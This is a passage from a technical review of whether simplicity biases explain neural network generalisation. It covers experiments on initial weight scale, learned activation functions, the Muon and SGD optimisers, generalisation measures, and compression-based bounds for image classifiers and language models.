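There are roughly 2^*K* functions whose shortest description takes *K* bits. Suppose that random weights compute a given function with a probability proportional to 2^(−α*K*), where α measures the strength of the bias. The total probability of all the functions with complexity *K* is then

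$$P(K)\propto 2^{K}\times 2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With α = 1, the two factors cancel, and a random network is as likely to compute a 20-bit function as a 120-bit one. With α = 0.8, any single 20-bit function is still about 10²⁴ times more probable than any single 120-bit one, but there are so many more 120-bit functions that, as a group, they are about a million times more probable. The measured priors fit this account. In 100 million random networks with σ = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of Lempel-Ziv complexity, whereas with σ = 8 it was concentrated on complex functions.

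How far the bias can be weakened before a network stops generalising depends on the number of training examples, because they rule out most of the complex functions. After training on *m* of the 128 inputs, 2^(128−*m*) functions still fit. For a rough calculation, suppose the target takes 20 bits to describe and all the other fits take the full 128. With 32 examples and α = 1, the target is about 4,000 times more probable than all the other fits together. With α = 0.8, the other fits are together about 800 times more probable than the target, so a network that sampled from this prior would almost always predict at chance. With 64 examples, α would have to fall to about 0.6 before the other fits became more probable than the target.

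Larger initial weights might also raise the test error by disrupting training, without any help from the prior. Mingard and colleagues addressed this possibility by predicting the complexity of the learned functions from untrained networks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of learning a function of complexity *K* from *m* examples is approximately

$$P(K\mid S)\propto P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\epsilon)^m\big\rangle_K.$$

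Here ε is the share of all inputs on which a function disagrees with the target, so (1 − ε)^*m* is roughly its chance of fitting *m* random examples. The brackets denote an average over the five functions of complexity *K* with the fewest errors. The first factor depends only on the untrained network, and the second only on the target. Their product reproduced the main features of the complexity distribution of networks trained with a variant of SGD. This held for three targets, several training set sizes and both values of σ, which is good evidence that the change in the prior, rather than a failure of training, caused most of the difference.

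In another experiment, they trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. For a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit, errors increased in proportion to the limit once it exceeded the complexity of the target. Raising the limit made almost no difference for networks with σ = 1, because they hardly ever learned the more complex functions it allowed. For one target, none of 10,000 trained networks with σ = 1 learned a function with a complexity above about 70, and none of 10,000 with σ = 8 learned one below about 70. The bias in the σ = 1 networks thus had nearly the same effect as a hard limit on capacity.

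The same pattern appeared in larger networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with the size of the initial weights and with depth, which pushes networks further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST, the advantage of small initial weights shrank when a quarter or half of the training labels were wrong.

These experiments support the claim that the strength of a simplicity bias affects generalisation, but they do not separate description length from other measures of simplicity. On MNIST, the team measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which is related to sensitivity. This ratio rose with σ, as Lempel-Ziv complexity did for Boolean functions. In earlier work on random tanh networks, larger weights also produced higher-frequency functions. The counting argument applies to sensitivity too. Almost every Boolean function of seven bits has an average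 sensitivity near 3.5, so the number of such functions would outweigh a weak enough preference for low sensitivity.

Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ = 1, so their results show what happens when the bias weakens, but not whether the usual strength is best.

### Whether training erases the effect of the initial weights

Das and colleagues asked whether the initial weights still matter after training on photographs. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 scales of initial weights, from 0.1 to 2.5 times the standard size. They combined each scale with five optimisers and five batch sizes, and trained each combination from ten random starts, for a total of 6,250 networks. They called the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst scales the network's memory of its initialisation. The table shows results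 for batches of 128 images.

| Training recipe | Accuracy, smallest weights | Accuracy, largest weights | Best minus worst scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 85.0% | 58.6% | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 88.1% | 64.3% | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a strong penalty on large weights | 88.6% | 88.4% | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 4.3 points |
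| Tuned SGD | 94.2% | 94.2% | 0.0 points |

In the first row, training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale, so the networks with large initial weights had fitted the training images but generalised badly. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the difference. The tuned recipe in the last row combines a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), weight decay, and random cropping and flipping of the images. The team tested it only at the smallest and largest scales, so a difference at a scale in between is possible, though unlikely.

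Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that has two weights and computes *f*(*x*) = *abx*. Let *g* be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product *ab*. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-b\,g,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-a\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2-b^2\right)=0.$$

The difference *D* = *a*² − *b*² keeps its initial value however long training lasts. If the product ends at *p*, the squared norm of the final weights is

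$$a^2+b^2=\sqrt{D^2+4p^2}.$$

For *p* = 1, this is 2 if training starts with *D* = 0, but about 9.2 if it starts with *D* = 9. Weight decay of strength λ makes *D* shrink as *e*^(−2λ*t*), where *t* is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Finite steps also change *D*, but only in proportion to the square of the learning rate, so even very long training at a low learning rate changes *D* little.

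The formula for weight decay roughly predicts the real network's behaviour. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weak penalty with λ*t* ≈ 0.94 left a difference of 17.4 points between scales, and in the two-weight model it would leave about 15% of *D*. A penalty five times stronger reduced the difference to under one point, and in the model it would remove almost all of *D*. However, the model does not explain the loss of accuracy, because two settings of its weights with the same product compute the same function whatever their norms.

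Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the prior over functions. One reason to doubt that their results conflict with those of Mingard and colleagues is that the two teams ask different questions. Mingard's group wants to explain why networks that can memorise their data generalise at all, and sets aside how to improve a network that already generalises. Even the worst ResNet-9 in the table classified 58.6% of the test images correctly, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

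Second, the change in scale probably had little effect on the prior in ResNet-9. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a fixed mean and spread across the batch. Making a layer's weights 25 times larger therefore has no effect on its output once that output is normalised. But the gradient becomes 25 times smaller, and a step of a given size changes the direction of the longer weight vector about 25 times less, so each SGD step changes the direction of the weights about 625 times less. The networks with large initial weights may therefore have generalised worse because they fitted the training images before their features had adapted enough. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which offsets much of this slowdown.

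The team tracked weight norm and accuracy, but did not measure the frequency, sensitivity or description length of the learned functions. Their experiment shows that the training recipe can determine whether the initial scale matters. It does not show whether the less accurate networks computed more complex functions.

### Activation functions learned for each task

An experimenter can also change the activation function, which affects the prior more directly than weight scale does. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each task, then checked whether the resulting networks were more complex than ReLU networks. They represented each activation function as straight lines joining its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5, so it could be smooth, wavy or jagged. The search repeats three steps.

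1. Give a network new random weights and split the training data into two parts at random.
2. Train the weights on the first part while keeping the activation function fixed.
3. Adjust the activation function to lower the error on the second part.

The weights and the split change every time, so the search favours activation functions that help new networks generalise rather than ones that suit a single set of weights.

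The team measured complexity by total variation. They drew lines between pairs of training inputs, evaluated the network at points *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ along each line, and averaged

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(x_i)-f(x_{i-1})\right|$$

over many lines. An output that rises from 0 to 1 scores 1, whether it rises gradually or jumps. An output that goes from 0 to 1 and back five times scores 10. Total variation therefore measures how much the output goes up and down, but not how steeply, whereas a sudden jump contains more high frequencies than a gradual rise. In practice, Teney and colleagues found that it correlated closely with a Fourier measure.

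| Task | Benefit over ReLU | Complexity of the most accurate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (four data sets) | Very small | About the same as for ReLU networks |
| Predicting the class number of the same images | Clear | Higher than for ReLU networks |
| Classifying rows of tables (16 data sets) | Varied from small to large | Low for some data sets, high for others |

For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a widely used smoothed version of ReLU. A search that started from a flat line found wave-shaped functions that looked nothing like ReLU but worked about as well. The first result fits the earlier suggestion that researchers adopted components like GELU because they suit the data.

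The second task used the same images and classes, but the network had to output the class number as a single value. In CIFAR-10, for example, cars are class 1 and trucks are class 9, although they look alike. The output therefore has to change a lot between similar images, and pass through values that stand for unrelated classes such as birds and frogs. In ordinary classification, each class has its own output, which only has to separate that class from the others. On the single-output task, more complex networks were more accurate, and the learned activation functions made networks both more complex and more accurate. On ordinary classification, accuracy and complexity showed no clear correlation. Whether a simplicity bias suits a task therefore depends on how the classes are encoded as well as on the images.

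Tables often contain columns, such as the day of the week, where a small change in the input can change the answer abruptly. ReLU networks often do worse than decision trees on such data, but networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. Giving each column its own learned function worked even better, possibly because some columns need abrupt changes and others do not. The team also reports that learned activation functions can steer networks towards different image features when several predict the label, and can remove the delay in grokking.

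These results are evidence that the usual bias can be too strong, which the experiments with weight scale could not show. They are weaker evidence that complexity itself caused the improvement, because the search selected activation functions for accuracy and the team measured complexity only afterwards. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned functions reached different accuracies at the same total variation, so the search had also changed something that total variation does not capture.

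### Optimisers that learn all directions at once

In linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest directions first. Muon, a popular optimiser for training language models, removes this ordering. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied how this affects the solutions that networks reach.

The gradient for a weight matrix has the singular value decomposition *G* = *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain directions and the diagonal matrix *S* contains the singular values. SGD takes a step proportional to −*G*, so it moves furthest along the directions with the largest singular values. Muon sets every non-zero singular value to 1 and takes a step proportional to −*UV*ᵀ, so it moves equally far along all the directions whose singular values were non-zero. The theory covers a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which leaves out momentum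 and computes the singular values exactly.

In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero, the strength of a direction in each layer then grows in proportion to time until the network has learned it. The product of the two layers grows as the square of time, so a direction with singular value *s* in the target has the learned value

$$\sigma(t)=\min(t^2,\,s).$$

If the target has singular values 4, 2 and 1, spectral gradient descent finishes learning the smallest at time 1, the next at time 1.4 and the largest at time 2. At time 1, all three learned values are 1, so the effective rank is 3. Gradient descent from very small weights would instead pass through a matrix of almost rank 1. Both methods end at the same matrix here because the data determine it completely, so the order of learning can affect generalisation only if several solutions fit the data.

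### A digit against a single pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues first tested the optimisers on images with two predictive features. Each training image showed an MNIST digit and one extra bright pixel, whose position also gave the label. In some test images, the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, so the network's answer showed which feature it relied on.

A small convolutional network trained with SGD relied almost entirely on the digit for much of training, and at the end it still followed the digit more often than the pixel. With Muon, the network began to use the pixel earlier and ended up following it more often. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the optimisers changed how much each feature affected the output rather than whether the network represented it.

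SGD favours the digit in this experiment because of its size. Changing the digit alters many pixels, while moving the bright pixel alters only two. A preference for short programs would favour the bright pixel instead, because a linear classifier can use it and a list of ten pixel positions is enough to describe the rule, while recognising handwritten digits takes a far longer description. Frequency and weight norm can both explain why size matters, as with the large and small linear features in earlier experiments.

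The team then changed the brightness of the extra pixel, which left the rule for using it, and the length of that rule, the same. On images that contained only the digit, networks trained with SGD were more accurate than those trained with Muon when the pixel had been dim, and less accurate when it had been bright. Changing the brightness separates a feature's strength from its description length, but not from the frequency or the weight norm that a classifier needs to use it.

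The brightness test also helps reconcile the result with earlier work on Adam. In 2025 Vasudeva and colleagues argued that SGD's simplicity bias is harmful when a shortcut is present, and that Adam does better because it relies less on the simplest feature. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam also did worse than SGD when the pixel was dim. Neither optimiser is better at avoiding shortcuts in general, because SGD's preference for strong features leads it to the shortcut when the shortcut is stronger and protects the network when the intended feature is stronger.

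### A task in which low rank guarantees generalisation

The second test was whether the optimisers would find a structure that several tasks share. It used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encoded the same four items in its own code. Each source and destination had its own layer of weights, and all signals passed through one shared 64 × 64 weight matrix. The correct output for an item was the same at every destination.

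Training included only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs. Source 1 sent items to destinations 1 and 2, source 2 to destinations 2 and 3, and so on up to source 7, which sent items to destinations 7 and 1. The network could memorise the 14 pairs separately or learn one representation of the items that works for all 49.

Both optimisers fitted the training pairs almost perfectly. SGD produced a shared matrix of approximately rank 4, and the network gave the right output for the 35 unseen pairs. Spectral gradient descent produced a matrix with a much higher effective rank, and the network did badly on them.

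If the shared matrix has rank 4, fitting the 14 pairs guarantees correct outputs for the rest. The matrix reduces every signal to four numbers, and each destination uses a linear map to turn them into an output. The correct outputs for the four items are linearly independent, so the four-number summaries of the items from any one source must be independent too. Destinations 1 and 2 both give the correct outputs for the four items from source 1. Two linear maps that agree on four independent summaries agree on every summary, so destinations 1 and 2 use the same map. The same reasoning applies to destinations 2 and 3, and so on around the circle. All destinations therefore use the same map, and a source that works with one works with all of them. At a higher rank, destinations can use different parts of the signal, and fitting the 14 pairs no longer guarantees anything about the rest.

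SGD finds the shared solution because the gradients from all the training pairs add up along the shared directions, so these directions grow faster than directions that help fit only one pair. Spectral gradient descent takes an equal step in every direction, which removes this advantage.

This experiment comes closer than the others to isolating one definition. Every function the network can compute is linear, so the result cannot depend on how often the output oscillates. Changing the optimiser also altered both rank and generalisation in the way the argument requires. The experiment does not separate rank from the number of effective units, because the two are the same in a linear network, or from description length, because one shared rule is also shorter than 14 separate ones.

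### How far the advantage of SGD extends

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same effect in a small transformer with two attention layers. The training sequences moved around a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. Starting from 1, a forward step of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. Training included forward steps of 1, 2 and 3 and backward steps of 1 and 3, and the test was a backward step of 2. The transformer trained with SGD predicted the test sequences nearly as well as those with a forward step of 2, and it relied on one attention head more than the other. The transformer trained with Muon used both heads about equally and failed the test. Those trained with Adam and AdamW appeared to fail too.

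SGD lost its advantage under several changes that would bring the network closer to practice. The SGD transformer also failed when the team used the usual classification loss instead of squared error, or added layer normalisation or fully connected layers, and it struggled when each head had a lower rank. The result shows that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but gives little reason to expect SGD to do better in full-sized language models.

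Learning all directions together does not necessarily reduce accuracy on photographs either. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Das and colleagues, with batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.001, Muon reached 86.7% validation accuracy from the smallest initial weights, and SGD reached 85.6%. From the largest initial weights, Muon reached 85.0% and SGD 58.7%. A tuned SGD recipe did better than both, but Das and colleagues did not test a similarly tuned Muon.

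Switching optimisers changes the size and direction of every step as well as the order of learning. To vary the order more directly, Dragutinović and colleagues trained the transformer with AdamW but updated only part of the first attention head at the start, then the rest of that head, and finally the second head. This transformer predicted the unseen step better than one trained with ordinary AdamW, which suggests that learning in stages can itself help a network find the shared rule. However, the method's success varied greatly with the learning rate. Presenting the training sequences in stages while training with Muon, without restricting the weights, did not help.

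## Whether simplicity scores of trained networks predict test error

Researchers can also score the complexity of trained networks without changing how they are trained. If a particular kind of simplicity explains generalisation, networks with lower scores should have lower test error. One approach scores many networks that fit their training data and checks whether the scores rank them by test error. The other uses the score in a theorem that gives an upper bound on test error.

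### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared about 40 scores with the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. Their main analysis used 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped training each network at the same low loss, because otherwise a score could predict the gap just by measuring how closely a network had fitted its training data.

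The comparison uses Kendall's rank correlation, an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as 1 if the network with the higher score also has the larger gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. A score can do well on this test by detecting a single influential setting. For example, a score that captured depth perfectly and guessed on everything else would reach 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a controlled correlation, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth-only score's correlation then falls to 0.11.

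| Score | Overall correlation | Controlled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on each layer's largest singular value | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness bound, random changes to the weights | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness bound, worst-case changes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
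| Worst-case sharpness relative to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Unlike weight norm, it doesn't change when a ReLU unit's weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the function the same. The sharpness scores depend on how far the weights can move before the training error reaches about 10%. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise of about two percentage points gives a controlled correlation of 0.49, so the last score in the table does very well.

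Weight norm hardly predicts the generalization gap, and scores that correlate negatively with the gap tend to rank networks in the wrong order. Dropout partly explains this, since more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms.

Sharpness is the closest of these scores to description length and volume. If a network tolerates errors twice as large in every weight, each weight needs one fewer bit to store, and the region of good weights around the solution is larger. The results therefore support sharpness, description length and volume over norms as measures of simplicity. However, even the best score had a controlled correlation of only 0.15 when dropout varied, compared with 0.82 when depth varied.

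### Averages can hide complete failures

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) judged scores by their worst case. A score that predicts the effect of a change correctly in nine settings out of ten, and always gets it wrong in the tenth, has a good average, but a theory based on it is false in the tenth setting. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of two layers against three, with ten networks for each setting. For each pair, they recorded how often a score predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap.

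"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" tested 24 scores on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For every score, there was at least one pair of settings where it ranked their test errors in the wrong order every time. This criterion is strict because one such pair among many counts as a failure, so the breakdown by type of change between settings is more informative.

Most scores correctly predicted that more training data reduces the gap between training and test error, although some norm-based scores rose with the amount of data in shallow, narrow networks. Norm-based scores did better than the others when the learning rate changed. No score reliably predicted the effect of depth, although a few sharpness scores were right about many changes in depth, and one of these failed almost only on CIFAR-10. The effect of width was also hard to predict, partly because width hardly affected the gap. Only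 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width showed a difference larger than the noise.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a norm can predict the gap between training and test error in some experiments and fail in others. A support vector machine picks the shortest weight vector that classifies every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. A short vector then indicates that the classes lie far apart, and a bound based on its length can be accurate. But doubling the vector after training doubles its norm without changing any predictions. The norm reflects how the data and the training method interact, so it can predict the test error without determining it.

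### Scores that move while test error stays put

Small changes in training can alter a deep network's simplicity score without changing its predictions. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST with different amounts of data. With SGD, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the amount of data grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. Reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten raised it above 100,000. Test error differed little between the three training setups.

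The path norm also kept changing after the networks had classified every training image correctly. It fell slowly with SGD and rose about a hundredfold with Adam. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps enlarging the outputs after this point, which makes a network more confident without changing which class it picks.

A different kind of score, which combines weight norm with sharpness, was more stable across optimisers. But it gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on the three differed greatly. The bound based on the share of random networks that fit the data ranked the three data sets correctly and rose smoothly with the fraction of randomised labels. This supports using that share, or volume, as a measure of how well an architecture suits a task. The bound cannot explain differences between optimisers, because Zhang and Louis computed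 it from a Gaussian process, without training the network.

Lower sharpness does not guarantee lower test error either. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) trained transformers to distinguish two kinds of particle jet, with and without a penalty for breaking a known physical symmetry. With the penalty, the total curvature of the loss around the solution was about 12% of its value without it, and a smaller network could imitate the model more closely. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 94.0% with the penalty and 94.2% without it, though the penalty raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.4% on jets from a related particle absent from training. Glowacki measured curvature and imitation on one network of each kind, so the result is a counterexample but doesn't show how often lower sharpness occurs without lower test error.

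### Combining sharpness with size

Some of the failures may come from using one score where two are needed. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each network separate scores for sharpness and complexity. They looked only at pairs in which one network scored lower on both, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap. With random scores, this would happen about half the time.

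The scale at which sharpness was measured mattered most. For an 18-layer ResNet without batch normalisation, weight norm combined with the curvature exactly at the solution was wrong for 49.5% of pairs. Measuring the rise in loss after changing each weight by about half its size was wrong for 3.4%.

The choice of complexity score mattered in pools of networks with different architectures. In one pool of four, weight norm with large-scale sharpness was wrong for 29.9% of pairs. Replacing weight norm with function norm, which measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, reduced this to 2.1%. Function norm still had an error rate of about 30% on one architecture, a wide ResNet without batch normalisation.

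These results are weaker evidence about test error than they appear, because Cheng and colleagues measured the gap in loss, not in the share of mistakes. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles its function norm and roughly doubles the loss on confident mistakes, but leaves test error unchanged. Function norm may therefore partly predict the size of the loss on each mistake rather than the number of mistakes. It is also a poor measure of simplicity in the sense of frequency or description length, because the doubled function oscillates just as often and has practically the same program.

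### Frequency scores on image classifiers

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, develop a frequency-based simplicity score for CLIP, a family of large models trained to match images with text. They gradually replace only the coarse patterns of one image with those of another and record how much the model's class scores vary per unit of change in the image. They then do the same with the fine patterns. The simplicity score is the first result divided by the second, and they interpret a higher value as a stronger simplicity bias.

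To vary the bias, they replaced the ReLU units with smoother versions and trained the models further on each task. The parameter β is 1 for ordinary ReLU units and lower for smoother ones. In a 50-layer ResNet, the score rose from 1.59 with ordinary ReLU units to 2.42 with the smoothest ones, while an older score, based on total variation along lines between images, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. The best amount of smoothing depended on the task.

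| Test of the 50-layer ResNet | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of it, average accuracy | 90.7% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs, average F1 score | 34.9 | 36.6 | 36.5 | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 images altered to cause mistakes, accuracy | 41.2% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

The F1 score combines missed and false identifications. Chang and colleagues suggest that the small CIFAR-10 images carry most of their information in coarse patterns, while identifying the subjects of camera-trap photographs requires finer detail. The altered images in the last row contain tiny changes calculated to mislead the network. The models with the weakest simplicity bias resisted this attack best, but this pattern did not hold for a different kind of attack.

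The score does not rank different architectures by accuracy. With ordinary ReLU units, the 101-layer ResNet scored only 0.57 after training on CIFAR-10, far below the 50-layer ResNet, but was more accurate (96.9% against 96.0%). The score also concerns the frequencies in images, not the frequency of the function the network computes. A linear classifier that used only fine patterns would therefore score near zero, even though its output changes at a constant rate along any line.

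### From a short description to a guarantee

Correlations depend on which networks one happens to train, whereas the bound that Wilson uses applies to any network with a short enough description. For a given length, a counting argument is enough to derive it. Suppose one fixes a code before looking at the data, so that at most 2^*k* hypotheses have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. For a single hypothesis and *n* independent examples, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits the probability that the true risk exceeds the training error by more than *t* to e^(−2*nt*²). The probability that this happens for any of the 2^*k* hypotheses is at most 2^*k* times as large. Setting this product equal to δ gives

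$$2^k e^{-2nt^2}=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis of *k* bits or fewer therefore has a true risk at most *t* above its training error. For a description of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, *t* is about 24 percentage points. *t* depends on the square root of *k*/*n*, so halving it takes four times as many examples or a description about a quarter as long.

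Yang and colleagues use a stronger version for hypotheses that make no training errors. A hypothesis with true risk above ε fits *n* independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which is less than e^(−ε*n*). The same counting argument then gives

$$R(h)\le\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

or about 11% for the one-kilobyte hypothesis.

A network stored in the usual way is far too long for either formula to give a useful bound. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has about 1.65 million weights, or 53 million bits at 32 bits each. The first formula then gives a *t* of about 19, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. A bound is called vacuous if it is no better than the error rate of random guessing, and getting a non-vacuous bound requires extreme compression.

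### Bounds for image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first useful guarantees for networks of practical size by training them in a standard way and then compressing them. It notes that a 30-kilobyte network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy on ImageNet would have a sharp bound. The formula above confirms this, since with 1.28 million examples *t* is about 26 percentage points, which limits the test error to 36% when the actual error is 30%. But the paper's compressed networks were about ten times larger than 30 kilobytes, which raises *t* to about 82 points.

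Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, reduced the size by restricting training itself. They write the weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where θ₀ holds the random initial weights, *P* is a fixed random matrix and *w* is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only *w*. They also allow the entries of *w* to take only a few distinct values, which training adjusts, and give the common values shorter codewords. If *w* has 2,000 entries with seven possible values and the codewords average two bits, the network takes about 4,200 bits. For 50,000 examples, the basic formula then gives a *t* of about 17 points. Lotfi and colleagues use a somewhat tighter formula for the results in the table, which shows upper limits on the test error.

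| Data set | Random guessing | 2018 bound | Bound of Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

A well-trained network makes errors on about 6% of CIFAR-10 test images, so a limit of 58.2% is informative but loose. Using part of the training data to choose the prior lowers the limit to 16.6%. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this version explains less, because the prior is already a trained network, and testing it on the rest of the training data gives a comparable guarantee. The lower limit therefore comes mostly from something close to a test set rather than from a short description.

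The bounds also improved or worsened along with actual performance when the images, starting weights or architecture changed. Shuffling the images' pixels made the networks less compressible and worsened the bound. The bound improved when training started from a network already trained on other images, and when an architecture suited to rotated digits was used on a set of rotated digits.

### Bounds for language models

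Language models raise two further difficulties for generalization bounds. The words in a document depend on one another, so they are not independent examples. The usual loss also has no upper limit, because a model can assign a probability close to zero to the next word. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat each document as one example and mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform random guessing over the vocabulary of *V* tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least α/*V*, so the loss on a token is at most log₂(*V*/α) bits.

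Compressing models by combining the short list *w* with low-rank changes to the weight matrices gave useful bounds on the share of wrong next-token predictions, even for models with more than 800 million weights. Low-rank changes alone gave a vacuous bound. Larger models had better bounds and could be compressed further, which counts against the view that they only memorise more of their training text. This does not show that ordinary training of a larger model finds a shorter description, because the experimenter chooses the length of *w*, and a larger network may fit the data better with the same number of bits.

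*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points. If documents average 1,000 tokens, *n* becomes a thousand times larger, and the same value of *t* allows a description a thousand times as long. The model then needs much less compression, but the proof must account for the dependence between tokens.

### Whether the bounds describe the original network

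Zhang and Louis object that a tight compression bound may explain little about the original network. When they examined the bounds for image classifiers, the compressed networks had a large training error, which grew with the amount of data until it was close to their test error, whereas ordinary networks fit nearly all their training data. The bound was therefore close to the compressed network's test error largely because that network fit its training data badly.

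They also found that the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data, on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is probably partly due to their set-up, because the description length is roughly the number of entries in *w* times the bits per entry, and it can change little when they fix the number of entries. Lotfi and colleagues instead search for the number of entries that gives the best bound, which lets the description grow with more data. The objection about training error still applies, because it concerns which network the guarantee covers.

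### Why the verdict depends on the code

Compression bounds need a description of the network. One can also ask how many bits it takes to send the training labels, and the answer depends heavily on the code. A variational code describes the weights only as precisely as the predictions require. The sender and receiver agree on a prior *P* over the weights, and training produces a distribution *Q* of weights that all predict well. The cost in bits is

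$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[\sum_i-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Big],$$

where the first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the cost of narrowing *P* down to *Q*, and the second is the cost of correcting the predictions. A prequential code avoids the first term, because the receiver trains the same network on the labels already sent.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found that prequential codes compress labels far better than variational ones. A plain list of the CIFAR-10 training labels takes about 166,000 bits, so a network with 1.65 million weights can use only a tenth of a bit per weight before its own description is longer than the list. Practical variational codes usually treat the weights as independent, so they cannot exploit the many coordinated weight changes that leave the function the same. Both codes give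 upper limits on the shortest description, so a long variational code may mean only that the code is inefficient, not that the network compresses its data poorly.

The prequential code has a different drawback as an explanation. Its length should predict test performance very well, but mainly because it measures test performance. Each term in the length is the network's loss on a label it has not yet been trained on, so the total is a sum of test losses at increasing amounts of data. If the last few thousand labels take 0.3 bits each to encode, a network trained on the earlier ones has a test loss of about 0.3 bits.

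The local learning coefficient, which counts the extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated error halves, gives a third way to measure description length. A network with a lower coefficient should still work when its weights are stored less precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Pythia language models. The estimated coefficient correlated closely, and in some cases linearly, with how far the models could be compressed. This is evidence that the volume around a solution and the length of its description measure much the same thing in practice. The study compares two measures of complexity, so it does not show that either predicts test error.

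### A short description is enough, however one finds it

The proof of the basic bound does not depend on training, so the bound covers every hypothesis with a short codeword, including one found by exhaustive search or written by hand. A non-vacuous bound therefore shows that a short description is sufficient for the guaranteed accuracy, and that the task has a solution that is both short and reasonably accurate.

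The short descriptions that Lotfi and colleagues obtained do not show that training favors compressible networks. Their method allows only a short list of numbers to change, so it would produce compressible networks even if SGD had no preference for them. The 2018 bounds are more relevant to ordinary training because they start from networks trained in the standard way, but they are much looser.

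A classifier also doesn't need a short description to have low test error. If we changed an accurate classifier's answers on a million arbitrary images of random noise, its description would become far longer because it would have to specify those images, but its test error on photographs would stay the same. A network trained by SGD could likewise have a long description and still generalise well.

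Testing whether training favours short descriptions would require using the same method to compress networks trained by SGD and other networks that fit the same data equally well. If the SGD networks consistently had shorter descriptions, that would be evidence that training favours them. If their descriptions were no shorter, the bounds would still hold, but the short descriptions would come from the task, the architecture or the compression method.
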